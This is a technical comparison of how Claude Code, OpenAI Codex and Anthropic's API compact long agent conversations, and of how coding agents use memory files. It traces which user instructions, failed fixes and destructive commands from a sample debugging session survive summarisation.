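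**Skills.** A skill is a set of instructions for a particular job, such as committing and pushing code. Claude Code restores the skills the agent has used, up to 5,000 tokens each and 25,000 in total. It cuts the end off longer skills and drops the oldest if the total is too large, so a warning at the end of a long skill can disappear while the steps before it remain. *Harness Engineering* gives 25,000 tokens as the limit for each skill, but that is probably the limit for the total. According to the May 2026 documentation, Claude Code did not reload the list of available skills after `/compact`, so the agent could lose track of skills it hadn't yet used.

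The twelve files in the sample session average 7,500 tokens, which exceeds the 5,000-token limit on each restored file. If the three edited files are of average size, the agent gets only their paths and has to reopen them before it can continue editing.

In Anthropic's simulated session, the figures add up to about 22,200 tokens before compaction and 9,100 afterwards, without any restored files. About four-fifths of the new context is start-up text. The rest is the summary, which is 12% as long as the conversation it replaces. That conversation includes the hook messages that arrived during the work.

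At the same 12%, the sample session's summary would be about 17,600 tokens, longer than almost all of the summaries Anthropic had measured. Even if every allowance were full, the new context would hold about 90,000 tokens (20,000 of start-up text, 20,000 for the summary, 25,000 for files and 25,000 for skills), leaving 77,000 before the next compaction.

### The message to carry on

The harness wraps the summary in a short message explaining that the session continues an earlier conversation that ran out of context. It can add an instruction to resume the last task without asking the user any questions. The version in *Inside Claude Code's Compaction System* is a plain request to continue. The stricter version in the *source dump of claude code* also tells the model not to mention the summary or recap the work. If the agent was working on its own, an extra paragraph tells it not to greet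 the user or ask what to do.

This keeps the work moving but removes an easy chance to catch mistakes. The terminal shows a notice that compaction happened, but not the summary. If the agent began with a short recap, the user might notice that the rule about pushing was missing.

The instruction also conflicts with event B, which requires the agent to ask a question. If the summary includes the rule, the model should follow it over a general instruction to continue. But if the summary omits the rule and lists the push as the next step, everything in the model's context favours pushing.

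### The transcript on disk

Compaction doesn't delete the stored record of the session. In the *source dump of claude code*, the message to the model can include the path of the full transcript, with a suggestion to read it for details such as exact code, error messages or text the model wrote earlier. The agent can open the file with its ordinary tools.

Reading the whole transcript would defeat the purpose of compaction, since the conversation alone would bring back 147,000 tokens, so the agent has to search for a particular word or passage. Piebald lists a separate helper that searches the transcripts of past sessions, but it returns the matching sessions' identifiers, not the missing detail.

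If the summary reports that the first fix failed with a database error, the agent can look up the error. But the agent has no cue to look up a deleted cache directory that the summary omits. The message also doesn't list user instructions or past commands among the details worth looking up.

### The sample session after compaction

The table assumes an ordinary automatic compaction at event H, with no focus, standing instructions or session notes.

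| Event | What comes back without the summary | What depends on the summary |
|---|---|---|
| A: request to fix the test | Nothing | Sections 1 and 6 both call for it |
| B: leave migrations alone, ask before pushing | Nothing | Section 6 calls for it, but not word for word |
| C: twelve files read | Up to five files, or only their paths | Why each file matters |
| D: failed first fix | Nothing | Sections 4 and 5 may cover it, but the reason for the failure could be missing |
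| E: deleted cache directory | Nothing | No section calls for it by name |
| F: correction about the library | Nothing, though the new code may be in a restored file | Sections 4 and 6 both call for it |
| G: three edited files | These files first, or only their paths | What the agent changed and why |
| H: tests pass, push pending | Possibly an entry in the to-do list | Sections 7 to 9 cover the push, but the reason for waiting comes from B |

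The summary is likely to keep the correction in event F because the prompt emphasizes user feedback in the draft and again in section 4. Event B is also an instruction from the user, but it came early, caused no error and required no work. The model may treat it as background when it writes the summary, even though it is the only reason the push is still pending.

The user can protect event B by writing it into CLAUDE.md, which Claude Code reloads after every compaction, but the agent still has to follow it. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (Soldani, 2026), which was checked against version 2.1.322, calls an instruction in a project file a preference and a permission rule a control. If the user sets a permission rule that requires approval for every push, the harness enforces it whatever the summary contains. A similar rule could require approval for deletions, but it wouldn't help the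 agent remember the directory it has already deleted.

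## OpenAI Codex: a readable handoff summary or an encrypted one

Codex compacts a conversation when it reaches 90% of the model's context window, or earlier if the user sets a lower limit. With most outside providers, the model writes a short summary in plain text. With OpenAI's own models, Codex instead sends the history to an OpenAI server, which returns an encrypted item that the user can't read. Codex also keeps the user's recent messages word for word, so the rule about pushing in event B depends less on the summary than it does in Claude Code.

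Codex's code is public, except for what runs on OpenAI's servers. sam-saffron-jarvis (2026) examined it in early March 2026 in *Codex Compression (Compaction)*, and *Codex CLI Context Management Research* (2026) followed two weeks later. *OpenAI Codex 上下文压缩源码剖析*, a Chinese analysis that prints many of the functions, was online by June. The three agree on most points, but some of their numbers may be out of date, since Releasebot's *Codex Updates & Release Notes* (2026) lists version 0.170.0 on 18 November.

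### When Codex compacts

Each model can have its own compaction limit, and users can set a different one under `model_auto_compact_token_limit`. Codex never lets the limit exceed 90% of the window:

limit = min(chosen limit, 0.9 × context window)

*Mastering Context Compaction in Codex CLI* (2026) dates this cap to version 0.100.0 and quotes the reason for it: "too many backend errors where compaction fails due to overflows". If Codex has neither a context window size nor a limit for a model, it never compacts automatically.

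OpenAI can move the compaction threshold by changing the context window. In July 2026 it cut GPT-5.6's default window in Codex from 372,000 to 272,000 tokens, which lowered the cap on the threshold from 334,800 to 244,800. *OpenAI's Codex Context Cut Puts Enterprise AI Coding Workflows on Notice* reports that OpenAI published no reason for the cut. A user who sets the limit to 250,000 still gets 244,800, while a setting of 160,000 takes effect as written. By default, Codex treats only 95% of the window as usable, or 258,400 tokens here, so compaction at 244,800 happens when the usable window is about 95% full.

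The calculation is less certain for the newer GPT-6 models. OpenAI's developer page *GPT-6 Astra* lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens but a maximum input of 922,000. Ninety per cent of the full window would be 945,000, more than the model accepts, so Codex must use a smaller window or a lower limit for Astra. OpenClaw, an agent platform that can run Codex, lowers the limit to 260,000 tokens for OpenAI's fastest service level, according to its documentation page *Codex compaction and transcript mirror*. With a window of 272,000, the limit would already be below that cap, so some models in Codex probably have a larger window. The cap may also be a precaution against users who have raised the window themselves.

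Codex checks the token count when the user sends a message, before the model starts working on it. It checks again during the work, whenever the model has responded but still needs to continue, for example because it called a tool. If the user switches to a model whose context window is too small for the conversation, Codex first compacts the conversation with the old model.

Codex takes the count from the usage figures that the provider returns with each response, and an error in the count makes compaction happen too early or too late. Version 0.166.0 fixed a miscount of reasoning tokens in resumed sessions that had caused premature compaction. Version 0.167.0 began counting output that Codex retains from failed responses. By June 2026, users could also choose to count only the tokens added after the window's initial prefix. In the sample session, that would exclude most or all of the 20,000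 tokens of start-up text.

### Long tool results never enter in full

Codex also limits context growth before compaction by truncating each tool result as it records it. The limit depends on the model, and the fallback in the March 2026 code is 10,000 bytes, or about 2,500 tokens of ordinary text. Claude Code saves very long results to disk and gives the model the file path, but *Codex CLI Context Management Research* describes no saved copy in Codex.

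At the fallback limit, the twelve files in the sample session would take up 30,000 tokens instead of 90,000, and three test logs 7,500 instead of 45,000. The whole session would come to 69,500 tokens, far below any of the thresholds above. The agent might read long files in several pieces, however, which would add some of the omitted text back to the context.

The comparison below assumes that the model has a higher truncation limit, the session reaches its full 167,000 tokens, and the user has set the compaction limit to 160,000.

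### A sixty-word prompt

Codex writes a readable summary when the provider has no compaction service Codex can use. In March 2026, this meant every provider except OpenAI. By June, the code instead checked whether the provider supported remote compaction.

On this local path, Codex adds the summarisation prompt to the end of the conversation and sends it to the same model. The prompt has about sixty words, and *OpenAI Codex 上下文压缩源码剖析* puts Claude Code's at about 400. It presents the summary as a handoff to another language model that will resume the task, and asks for:

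- the current progress and main decisions
- important context, constraints and user preferences
- the remaining work, as clear next steps
- any critical data, examples or references needed to continue

In these versions, the prompt is compiled into the program, so it doesn't come from a server, though each model's main instructions can.

The request for constraints fits event B well. The list doesn't mention failed approaches or commands with lasting effects, so the summary can include events D and E only as progress, context or critical data. The prompt also has an instruction to be concise, so a model could easily omit an undone fix and a deleted cache directory as unnecessary for the next step.

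Users can replace the prompt through the `compact_prompt` setting or a separate file. According to the Chinese analysis, text after the `/compact` command also replaces it, whereas Claude Code adds such text to its nine sections. If so, a user who asks Codex only to keep the test results also removes the prompt's request for constraints.

If the summary request is too long, Codex removes the oldest item and retries until the request fits. Unlike Claude Code, it shows the user how many items it trimmed. In the printed code, it trims only the copy it sends to the model and later collects the user's messages from the untrimmed history. Event B could therefore survive even if Codex trimmed it from the summary request.

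### Which user messages stay

Codex then builds a new history. It goes through the user's messages from newest to oldest and keeps them until they fill 20,000 tokens. If a message doesn't fit, Codex truncates it and stops. It puts the messages back in their original order and adds the summary at the end, also as a user message. It discards the model's replies, the tool calls, the tool results and any earlier summary.

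In the sample session, all dialogue and edits together total 12,000 tokens, so events A, B and F fit easily within the budget. But if the developer had pasted a 25,000-token error log into a message between events B and F, Codex would keep the correction in event F, fill the rest of the budget with part of the log, and drop the original request and the rule about pushing. The agent would then depend on the summary again for that request and rule.

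The limit also prevents an endless loop. According to a November 2025 commit note in *Commit graph*, a mirror of the repository's history, Codex could compact forever if the user's messages alone exceeded the compaction limit.

The same note warns that having several user messages "confuses the model". One likely difficulty is that the new context lacks the model's side of the dialogue. If event F reads "No, use the other one", the new context contains the correction but not the proposal it answers. At event H, the agent has asked whether it may push, and the developer replies "Yes". The session is over the limit of 160,000 tokens, so Codex compacts before the agent reads the reply. The agent then sees the rule about asking and the word "Yes", but not its own question. Unless the summary mentions the question, the agent can't tell what the developer approved.

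Codex puts a fixed paragraph before the summary to tell the model that another language model did the earlier work and that it should build on this work without duplicating it. At the next compaction, Codex uses this paragraph to recognise the old summary, so it doesn't treat it as a user message. The model reads the old summary when it writes the new one, which then replaces it. Codex does not rewrite the user messages it keeps.

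Codex warns users that long threads and repeated compaction can make the model less accurate, and advises them to start new threads where possible. sam-saffron-jarvis found this warning after manual compaction. In the June code, the warning is issued at the end of the function that both manual and automatic compaction use.

Codex reloads little else. It supplies the working directory, date, permissions and similar settings again, immediately if the agent is in the middle of a task and otherwise with the next user message. The Chinese analysis finds no step that restores recent files, skills or plans, and reports that only Claude Code reuses session notes as a summary. A Codex agent would have to reopen the three files from event G before editing them further.

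### The encrypted item

With OpenAI's models, Codex sends the history and its base instructions to the `/responses/compact` endpoint of OpenAI's Responses API. The March 2026 version of the request has no field for Codex's own summarisation prompt, so changing `compact_prompt` probably has no effect here. OpenAI hasn't published the prompt that its server uses.

OpenAI's *Compact conversation*, the endpoint's reference page, describes the output as all user messages followed by one compaction item. It doesn't mention a token budget for the user messages. Codex removes developer messages from the returned list because it supplies its own instructions again, then replaces its history with the remaining items. By June 2026, the code also had a second version of this path behind a feature flag.

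If the history is too long for the endpoint, Codex removes tool results and developer messages from the end until it fits. In the sample session, the final test log would be among the first items removed, so the summary might be made without the evidence that the tests had passed. The local path would remove the oldest material instead. If the server request fails, the March code doesn't retry it, and the current turn ends with an error.

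In its compaction guide, OpenAI writes that the item carries forward "key prior state and reasoning" and is "opaque and not intended to be human-interpretable". *Codex CLI Context Management Research* claims that it also preserves the model's "latent understanding", but the documentation doesn't support this. In the guide, OpenAI calls the result a summary that the model produces and mentions that reasoning effort settings apply while the model produces it. The item may well contain ordinary text in encrypted form.

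The reference page's example also suggests that a model writes the compaction item. The conversation is a single request for a landing page for a dog petting café. The compaction takes in 139 tokens and generates 438, of which 64 are reasoning. Compacting such a short conversation makes no sense in practice, but it serves as an illustration. A user can read the original request, some identifiers, and the token counts, while the item's content appears only as a string of unreadable characters.

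### What the API keeps and what developers must supply again

Developers building their own agents can use OpenAI's compaction without Codex. They can set a `compact_threshold` in an ordinary request; OpenAI's examples use 200,000 tokens. If the context crosses the threshold while the server is producing a response, the server compacts it, sends the compaction item in the same response, and continues. Developers can also request compaction by adding a `compaction_trigger` at the end of the input or by calling the separate endpoint.

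The methods differ in what they preserve:

| Method | Reasoning and output-format settings changed during the conversation | Tools added during the conversation |
|---|---|---|
| `compact_threshold` | The server restates the latest values after the item | The server stores their definitions in the encrypted item |
| `compaction_trigger` | The developer must send them again | The developer must send them again |
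| `/responses/compact` | The developer must remove the changes first and send the latest values afterwards | The developer must send them again |

For remote tool servers, automatic compaction saves only a label, and the developer must supply the current address and credentials. OpenAI's guide is precise about settings and tools but has no comparable rules for the user's constraints, failed attempts or past commands. So a developer can predict whether a tool will still be available after compaction, but not whether the agent will remember deleting a directory.

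The treatment of user messages also differs. OpenAI tells developers to pass on the separate endpoint's output unchanged, which keeps the user's messages in plain text. After automatic compaction, however, developers who manage the message list themselves may, according to the guide, drop everything before the latest compaction item to keep requests small and fast. If they do this with the sample session, the model receives the rule about pushing only inside the encrypted item, and the agent loses the protection that Codex gives event B.

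### How a user can check what the agent remembers

A user of the local path can read the summary and correct it, for example by telling the agent about the deleted directory if the summary leaves it out. On the server path, the user can check only the plain-text messages and the agent's behaviour. Outside tools have the same problem. OpenClaw records when Codex starts and finishes a compaction, but it can't show a readable summary or an auditable list of what Codex kept.

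The user can instead ask the agent why the first fix failed or which commands deleted something. The user then has to compare the answer with an independent record, since a plausible answer may be a guess. Correctly repeating the rule about pushing would not show what the encrypted item contains, because the agent may have read the rule in the user's message.

A correct answer also covers only the fact the user asked about. To be sure a fact will be available later, the user has to put it somewhere readable, such as a new message or a project file.

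OpenAI acknowledges in *GPT-6 Astra*, its launch announcement of September 2026, that a compaction may lose the reason a fix failed or how a part of the code works. This is the risk in event D. It remains even though OpenAI has trained models to work across several context windows since 2025 (*Building more with GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max*).

### The sample session on both paths

The table shows what the agent has in its context after one compaction, before it opens any files again.

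| Event | Local path | Server path |
|---|---|---|
| A: request to fix the test | The user's exact words | The user's exact words |
| B: leave migrations alone, ask before pushing | The user's exact words | The user's exact words |
| C: twelve files read | Only what the summary mentions | Only what the encrypted item contains |
| D: failed first fix | Possibly in the summary, which the user can check | Possibly in the item, which the user can't check |
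| E: deleted cache directory | Possibly in the summary, but the prompt doesn't ask for it | Possibly in the item, under unknown instructions |
| F: correction about the library | The user's exact words, without the agent's proposal | The user's exact words, probably without the proposal |
| G: three edited files | The summary should cover the progress, and the edits are on disk | The item may cover them, and the edits are on disk |
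| H: tests pass, push pending | The prompt asks for remaining work | The item may cover it |

Both paths preserve the user's messages better than the record of the agent's actions. After compaction, the agent can quote an instruction not to touch the migrations folder, but it may be unable to say whether it obeyed. Inspecting the folder would help it find out, but would not show who deleted a cache directory.

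Codex also has a separate reviewer, called Guardian, that can approve or refuse some of the agent's proposed actions and keeps its own history. According to *Codex CLI v0.153.0* (2026), compaction could erase that history in earlier versions, so Guardian might reconsider an action it had already refused. Since version 0.153.0, its record of approvals and refusals survives compaction and restarts. If Guardian had refused the push, the refusal would still be on record even if the agent's summary left it out.

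### What the session files keep

Codex saves each session and replays it when the user resumes. On the local path, the saved entry for a compaction can contain the summary as text. sam-saffron-jarvis found that on the server path, Codex sets the entry's message to an empty string because it has no readable summary to store. Someone who opens the session file to find out what the agent remembers will therefore learn much less if the session used an OpenAI model.

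Codex also keeps its undo snapshots through compaction. The model doesn't receive them, but the user can still run `/undo`, and so may be able to reverse a change that is no longer in the model's context.

The paragraph that introduces a local summary doesn't include the location of the earlier conversation, whereas Claude Code's message can include a path to the transcript. According to OpenAI's announcement, an experimental mode introduced with version 0.153 in September 2026 lets Astra keep notes across context windows and search earlier windows, including old messages and tool results. In the sample session, the agent could search for the error from event D even if its notes didn't mention it, but nothing would prompt it to search for event E.

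The mode also shows the model how much of its token budget remains and lets it start a new window with the `new_context` tool. *Codex CLI v0.153.0* warns that the new window starts without a summary. *Experimental Context Management / Compaction in Codex*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, adds that the agent continues from its saved notes and history. Both can be true, but the notes then have to contain the information a summary would have provided.

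At launch, users had to switch the mode on in their configuration file. *Codex CLI v0.153.0* reports that the mode is limited to ChatGPT Plus, Pro and Pro Lite accounts and that Codex silently ignores the setting on other accounts, so a user could believe that old windows are searchable when they aren't. OpenAI promised to make the mode the default for Astra "in the coming weeks". The notes for version 0.170.0 list further work on the history and notes tools, but that doesn't show whether the default has changed.

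## Anthropic's API: retention rules the developer sets

Developers who build their own agents on Claude use Anthropic's API, the interface through which a program sends requests to the model. The API doesn't include Claude Code's nine-section prompt or its file reloading. Anthropic's servers can compact the conversation or clear old tool results, but developers must turn these features on and can choose when each one starts and what it keeps unchanged. With the default compaction settings, none of the user's messages survive word for word. The rule in event B then survives only if the summary includes it, and the summary prompt doesn't mention the user's instructions.

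The API has two kinds of compaction, both in beta as of November 2026 according to Anthropic's *Compaction overview*. Threshold compaction starts automatically once the conversation reaches a set size. On-demand compaction starts when the developer's program requests a summary. Anthropic recommends the on-demand kind wherever it is available.

### Compaction at a token threshold

The developer turns on threshold compaction with one parameter in an ordinary request. When the input exceeds the trigger, the API has the model summarise the conversation, puts the summary in a "compaction block" at the start of the response, and then continues the response. In May 2026, Anthropic's *Compaction* gave a default trigger of 150,000 input tokens and a minimum of 50,000. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, sells access to Claude through its Bedrock service, and its own *Compaction* still had the same numbers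 and default prompt in October.

The developer's program sends the block back with every later request, and the API ignores all messages before it. The program can delete the old messages or keep sending them, with the same result for the model. The system prompt stays in effect because it isn't one of the messages, so it is the safest place for a standing rule. The API doesn't reread files from disk. If the agent needs the three files from event G again, it has to open them, or the developer's program has to supply them.

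The sample session would reach the 150,000-token trigger at about the final test run, a little earlier than in Claude Code. The summary also covers the message the user has just sent, so if the user's "Yes" to the pending push takes the conversation over the trigger, the agent sees only the summary's version of that answer.

Compaction also makes costs harder to track. In Anthropic's example, the model reads 180,000 tokens and writes 3,500 for the summary, then reads 23,000 and writes 1,000 for the reply. The main usage fields in the API response count only the tokens for the reply, so a developer who relies on them would miss 89% of the billed input tokens. The complete figures are in a separate list called `iterations`.

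Model support depends on the platform. In May, Anthropic's list included Claude Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6. In October, AWS listed only Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 for threshold compaction, and gave Opus 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 as examples of models that support on-demand compaction.

### What the default prompt leaves open

Most of the default prompt's roughly eighty words explain what the summary is for. The instruction about content is to write down anything helpful, "including the state, next steps, learnings etc."

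Event G belongs in the state and event H in the next steps, while the failed fix and the library correction could count as learnings. The prompt doesn't mention constraints, user preferences or commands with lasting effects, though a capable model may well include the rule about pushing as helpful information. Codex's local prompt is shorter but lists both constraints and preferences as things to include.

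Developers can write their own prompt in the `instructions` parameter, which completely replaces the default. In one example, Anthropic tells the model to focus on code snippets, variable names and technical decisions. A developer who copied it would no longer be asking for next steps, so the summary might describe the payment code well but omit the pending push.

The model that handles the request also writes the summary. In May, Anthropic offered no way to have a cheaper model do it.

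### When the summary comes back empty

If the agent has tools, the model occasionally calls one during compaction instead of writing a summary. The API then returns a compaction block whose content is `null`. Anthropic documented this failure in May 2026 and may have fixed it since.

Claude Code had the same problem in 2.79% of summary requests with Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic gives no figure for the API, where the rate could differ because the default prompt does not ban tools.

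Anthropic's remedy is a custom prompt that forbids tool calls. Custom instructions replace the default ones, which ask for state, next steps and learnings, and Anthropic's suggested text asks only for the information relevant to continuing the task. A developer who wants both the ban on tool calls and the default's list has to include both in the new prompt.

It is unclear whether the API also ignores the messages before an empty block. If it does, the agent loses the history and gets nothing in its place. A program can avoid this by checking that the block has content before deleting the original messages or sending the block back.

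### Pausing to add messages back

With `pause_after_compaction` turned on, the API stops after writing the summary and returns it to the developer's program. The program can then add messages after the summary before continuing the conversation.

Anthropic's sample code adds back the last three messages, which works well in a chat, where they are the previous exchange and the user's current message. But an agent's tool results also arrive as user messages, so the last three messages may be two tool results and the call between them. In the sample session, they could include the final test log but not the user's early rule about pushing.

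Instead of choosing messages by age, the program could store every message the user typed and add them all back, much as Codex does. Events A, B and F would fit easily within the 12,000 tokens of dialogue and edits, and the agent would have the user's exact words again.

A pause also lets a developer limit the total number of tokens a task uses. Anthropic's example sets the trigger at 100,000 tokens and the budget at three million. The program estimates usage by multiplying the number of compactions by the trigger, instead of adding up the tokens actually used. After the thirtieth compaction, it adds a message asking the model to finish its current work and summarise the final state.

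### Compaction on demand

In the newer kind, the developer's program sends the messages to be shortened and gets back only a compaction block. The program then puts the block at the start of the conversation in place of those messages. Recent messages can stay as they are, and the agent can continue working while the model writes the summary.

The block must come first, so the program can preserve the end of a conversation word for word but not the beginning. Claude Code's "Summarize from here" option does the reverse. Through the API, a developer has to repeat event B after the block or put it in the system prompt.

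The summary is readable, unlike the item that OpenAI's server returns to Codex, but each block carries a signature, and the API rejects the block if anyone has changed its text. If a developer notices that the summary leaves out the deleted cache directory, they can't add that fact to the block, but they can put it in a separate message or request another summary with better instructions.

AWS adds that custom instructions can have up to 16,384 characters and that a classifier checks them before the model starts. If the classifier flags them, the API returns a refusal without a summary block. The API also returns no block if the model refuses, runs out of room for its answer, or receives more text than its window can hold. A missing block is easier to handle than an empty one, because the program still has the old messages and receives nothing that could replace them.

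The block can also record which tools the developer added or removed during the conversation, so that the agent keeps the same tools after compaction.

### Clearing old tool results

Clearing works without a summary, and Anthropic's *Context editing* lists it as available on all supported Claude models, though still in beta. When the conversation exceeds the trigger, the API removes the contents of the oldest tool results first and puts a placeholder in their place. The developer can change five settings:

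| Setting | Default | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| `trigger` | 100,000 input tokens | When clearing starts; developers can also set it as a number of tool calls |
| `keep` | 3 | How many of the most recent tool calls keep their results |
| `clear_at_least` | None | The minimum number of tokens to remove; if the API can't remove that many, it clears nothing |
| `exclude_tools` | None | Tools whose calls and results always stay |
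| `clear_tool_inputs` | Off | Whether the details of each call go together with its result |

The minimum exists because clearing invalidates part of the prompt cache. With a minimum of 30,000 tokens, for example, the API wouldn't clear two old files of 7,500 tokens each.

Anthropic reasons that the model no longer needs old results once it has processed them. Clearing therefore suits work in which the agent reads something once and draws a conclusion, but it fits the sample session less well. The start-up text and the first eleven files come to 102,500 tokens, so the default trigger would take effect while the agent was still reading. The API would clear eight of the eleven files before the agent tried its first fix. If the agent then needed a cleared file, it would have to read it again, and the new copy could push out another file.

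The API edits only what the model receives, so the program's own copy of the conversation stays complete. Developers can reverse clearing by changing the settings, provided the full history still fits in the context window. The API reports how much it cleared, for instance eight tool calls and 50,000 tokens, and developers can preview the effect with a separate token-counting request. An agent with Anthropic's memory tool gets a warning before clearing starts so it can save notes.

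If a program uses both clearing and on-demand compaction, the model that writes the summary receives the program's uncleared copy of the conversation, because a request for a summary can't include clearing rules. The summary could include the error message from event D even if clearing had removed it from the agent's context. But a conversation that fitted in the window only because of clearing may be too long to summarise.

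### Twenty tool calls with five kept

Suppose the agent in the sample session makes twenty tool calls, including three test runs with 15,000 tokens of output each. The developer has set the trigger at 160,000 tokens, so the API clears tool results only once, after the final test run. Because `keep` is set to five, the results of calls 16 to 20 remain.

The table shows what the agent can still see. It assumes that `clear_tool_inputs` removes a call's details but leaves the name of the tool.

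| Call | Default settings | With `clear_tool_inputs` on |
|---|---|---|
| 1–12: read twelve files (event C) | Which files it read, but not their contents | That it read files twelve times |
| 13: run the tests | The command, but not the output | That it ran a command |
| 14: edit the code (event D) | The code of the failed fix | That it edited something |
| 15: run the tests again (event D) | The command, but not the error | That it ran a command |
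| 16: restore the old code and delete the cache directory (event E) | The command and its output | The command and its output |
| 17–19: edit three files (event G) | The edits and their results | The edits and their results |
| 20: run the tests (event H) | The command and its output | The command and its output |

With the default settings, the agent can still see its tool calls but not their results. It knows which files to reopen, and it has the code of the failed fix, so it could recognise the same idea if it came up again. As with Claude Code's idle clearing, the context shrinks to 47,000 tokens and keeps the user's messages and any comments the agent made on its work.

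Clearing the inputs as well would save comparatively little here, because the dialogue and edits together account for only 12,000 tokens. It would help more in sessions where the agent writes long files through its tool calls. However, the agent could then no longer tell which files it had read or what its first fix looked like.

The deletion in event E, call 16, would be next, once five more tool calls had pushed it out of the latest five. By default, the API would remove its output, which is probably short, and keep the command that deleted the directory. With input clearing on, the agent would see only that it had run some command.

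Developers can protect such commands with `exclude_tools`, but the setting works by tool name. If the agent runs its tests and its deletions through the same shell tool, excluding that tool would also keep all 45,000 tokens of test logs. To keep a record of deletions, a developer could give the agent a separate deletion tool and exclude only that one.

### A separate rule for the model's thinking

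Claude models can write out their reasoning before they answer or call a tool, and the API stores this reasoning in "thinking blocks". These blocks can contain information that appears nowhere else in the conversation, such as why the agent thought its first fix had failed. A separate rule determines how long they stay in the context.

The October 2026 version of Anthropic's *Context editing* lists how much earlier thinking each model keeps by default. Opus 4.5 and later, Sonnet 4.6 and later, and all Fable and Mythos models keep all of it. Older Opus and Sonnet models, and Haiku models up to version 4.5, keep only the thinking from the last turn.

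Developers can turn on the thinking rule and choose how many turns of thinking to keep. According to the November documentation, if they turn it on without choosing a number, the API keeps one turn on every model. In the October documentation, the API used the model's own default instead, so Anthropic either changed the behaviour or corrected the description. Under the November rule, a developer who turns on the setting for an Opus 5.5 agent without choosing a number would reduce the retained thinking from all turns to one.

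A message that holds only tool results continues the current turn, so a turn can contain many tool calls. Any other user message starts a new turn. In the sample session, the user's correction in event F starts a new turn, and with the number set to one, the API clears all earlier thinking. The test log from event D may still be in the context, but the agent's explanation of the log would be gone unless the agent had also written it in an ordinary message.

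Clearing thinking also invalidates the prompt cache from the first removed block onwards.

On newer models such as Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, thinking also makes it harder for developers to use their own code to shorten conversations. Editing an earlier turn can invalidate the thinking blocks in every later turn. For accounts created since 31 August 2026, the API rejects requests that contain invalid blocks unless the developer has told it to drop them. Clearing by Anthropic's servers never causes this problem. On-demand compaction can also preserve the thinking in recent turns under certain conditions, but developers who write their own summariser lose that thinking even if they keep the recent turns.

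### The older prompt with promises in it

Anthropic's SDKs, the code libraries for using the API, contain an older form of compaction that runs in the developer's own program. By default, it starts at 100,000 tokens. It replaces the whole history with a summary and lets the developer choose a cheaper model to write that summary. By October 2026, Anthropic had deprecated it in the TypeScript and Ruby SDKs and removed it from version 1.0 of the Python SDK.

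Anthropic had technical reasons for preferring server-side compaction. For example, the SDK can miscount tokens when the agent uses a tool that runs on Anthropic's servers, such as web search. In one documented case, it counts 334,400 tokens in a conversation that may hold only 63,000, because it counts cached text again each time the search tool reads it. The agent would then lose its history long before it needed to.

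The older prompt is much more specific, however. It has about 200 words under five headings, and it names several kinds of information that the server's default prompt leaves to the model's judgement:

| Event | Server's default prompt | Older SDK prompt |
|---|---|---|
| A: request to fix the test | Mentions the initial task | The core request and what counts as success |
| B: leave migrations alone, ask before pushing | Not named | Constraints, user preferences and promises to the user |
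| C: twelve files read | Possibly part of the state | Files the agent analysed, with paths where relevant |
| D: failed first fix | Possibly a learning | Approaches that didn't work, and why |
| E: deleted cache directory | Possibly part of the state | Possibly part of the completed work |
| F: correction about the library | Possibly a learning | Decisions and the reasons for them |
| G: three edited files | Part of the state | Files the agent created or changed |
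| H: tests pass, push pending | Next steps | Next steps, obstacles and open questions |

The line about promises gives event B a second way into the summary. If the agent answered the user's rule with "I'll ask you before I push", the summary should include the rule as a constraint and the answer as a promise. Neither Claude Code's nine sections nor Codex's local prompt has an explicit instruction to record promises.

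Even so, Anthropic advises against this kind of compaction for tasks that require precise recall of early details. Event B is such a detail. In Anthropic's illustration, a conversation of nearly 100,000 tokens shrinks to 2,000 to 3,000, which leaves little room for exact wording.

If the model calls a tool when the conversation is over the threshold, the SDK removes the unfinished call before asking for the summary. The model can make the call again afterwards if it still seems necessary. In event H, if that call were the push, the agent would have to decide again whether to push, with only the summary to go by.

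Developers can use the deprecated feature's prompt without the feature itself by copying the five headings into the `instructions` parameter of either server-side kind of compaction. The text is far below the limit of 16,384 characters. For the sample session, it would help to add a ban on tool calls and a request to list every command that deleted or installed something, which the older prompt also lacks.

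## Memory files: what agents write down before the conversation is cut

Unlike a summary, which the next compaction rewrites, a file stays on disk until somebody changes it. People write files such as CLAUDE.md and AGENTS.md to tell a coding agent how to work, and the agent writes notes about what it has learned. An instruction file can keep the user's rule from event B in the agent's context for as long as the user wants. The agent's notes may also preserve events from the work, such as the failed fix in event D, but only if the agent saves them and describes them correctly.

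### Files that people write

Claude Code loads CLAUDE.md at the start of every session. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* (June 2026 version) recommends using it for anything the user would otherwise have to explain again, such as build commands or a correction typed in the last session. An organisation, a user and a project can each have a CLAUDE.md, and a private CLAUDE.local.md holds one person's rules for one project. Claude Code combines these files instead of letting one replace another. If two rules contradict each other, Claude may follow either.

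Codex reads AGENTS.md instead of CLAUDE.md. According to a Codex guide from the documentation platform Mintlify, the program looks for this file in the user's Codex folder, the project's main folder and the current folder, and merges what it finds at startup, so an edit made during a session may not take effect until the next one. In June 2026 Claude Code didn't read AGENTS.md, but a CLAUDE.md that imports it gives both agents the same rules.

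Claude Code loads the main CLAUDE.md files in full regardless of length, but Anthropic advises keeping each one under 200 lines because Claude follows long files less reliably. The text reaches the model as a user message after the system prompt, and Anthropic doesn't guarantee that the model will follow it. The `/memory` command shows which of these files are loaded in the current session.

In event B, the ban on touching migrations may apply only to this repair, but in the project's CLAUDE.md it would apply to every colleague's sessions until somebody removed it. Putting the ban in CLAUDE.local.md keeps it out of colleagues' sessions, as long as the developer doesn't commit that file. If the user just types "remember to ask before pushing", Claude saves the rule in its own notes unless the user mentions CLAUDE.md.

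### Four ways for an agent to take notes

Claude Code keeps its notes in auto memory. Developers who use Anthropic's API can give their agent a memory tool, described in Anthropic's *Memory tool*. Codex has a memory feature, described in OpenAI's *Memories*. OpenClaw has the agent save notes just before compaction, according to its *Memory overview*.

| | Auto memory | Memory tool | Codex memories | OpenClaw |
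|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | On | Off until the developer adds it | Off | On |
| When a model writes | During the session, if it expects the note to be useful later | During the task, under a standing instruction | In the background, once a session has been idle | During the session, and in a hidden turn before compaction |
| What loads automatically | The first 200 lines or 25 KB of the index | Nothing, but the model must check the folder first | A short summary | Long-term memory, and recent daily notes after a reset |
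| What the agent has to look up | Topic files | Every file | The handbook and the session summaries | Other daily notes |
| Who can correct a note | The user, in any editor | The developer, who controls the storage | The user, though OpenAI advises against relying on manual edits | The user, in any editor |

### Claude Code's auto memory

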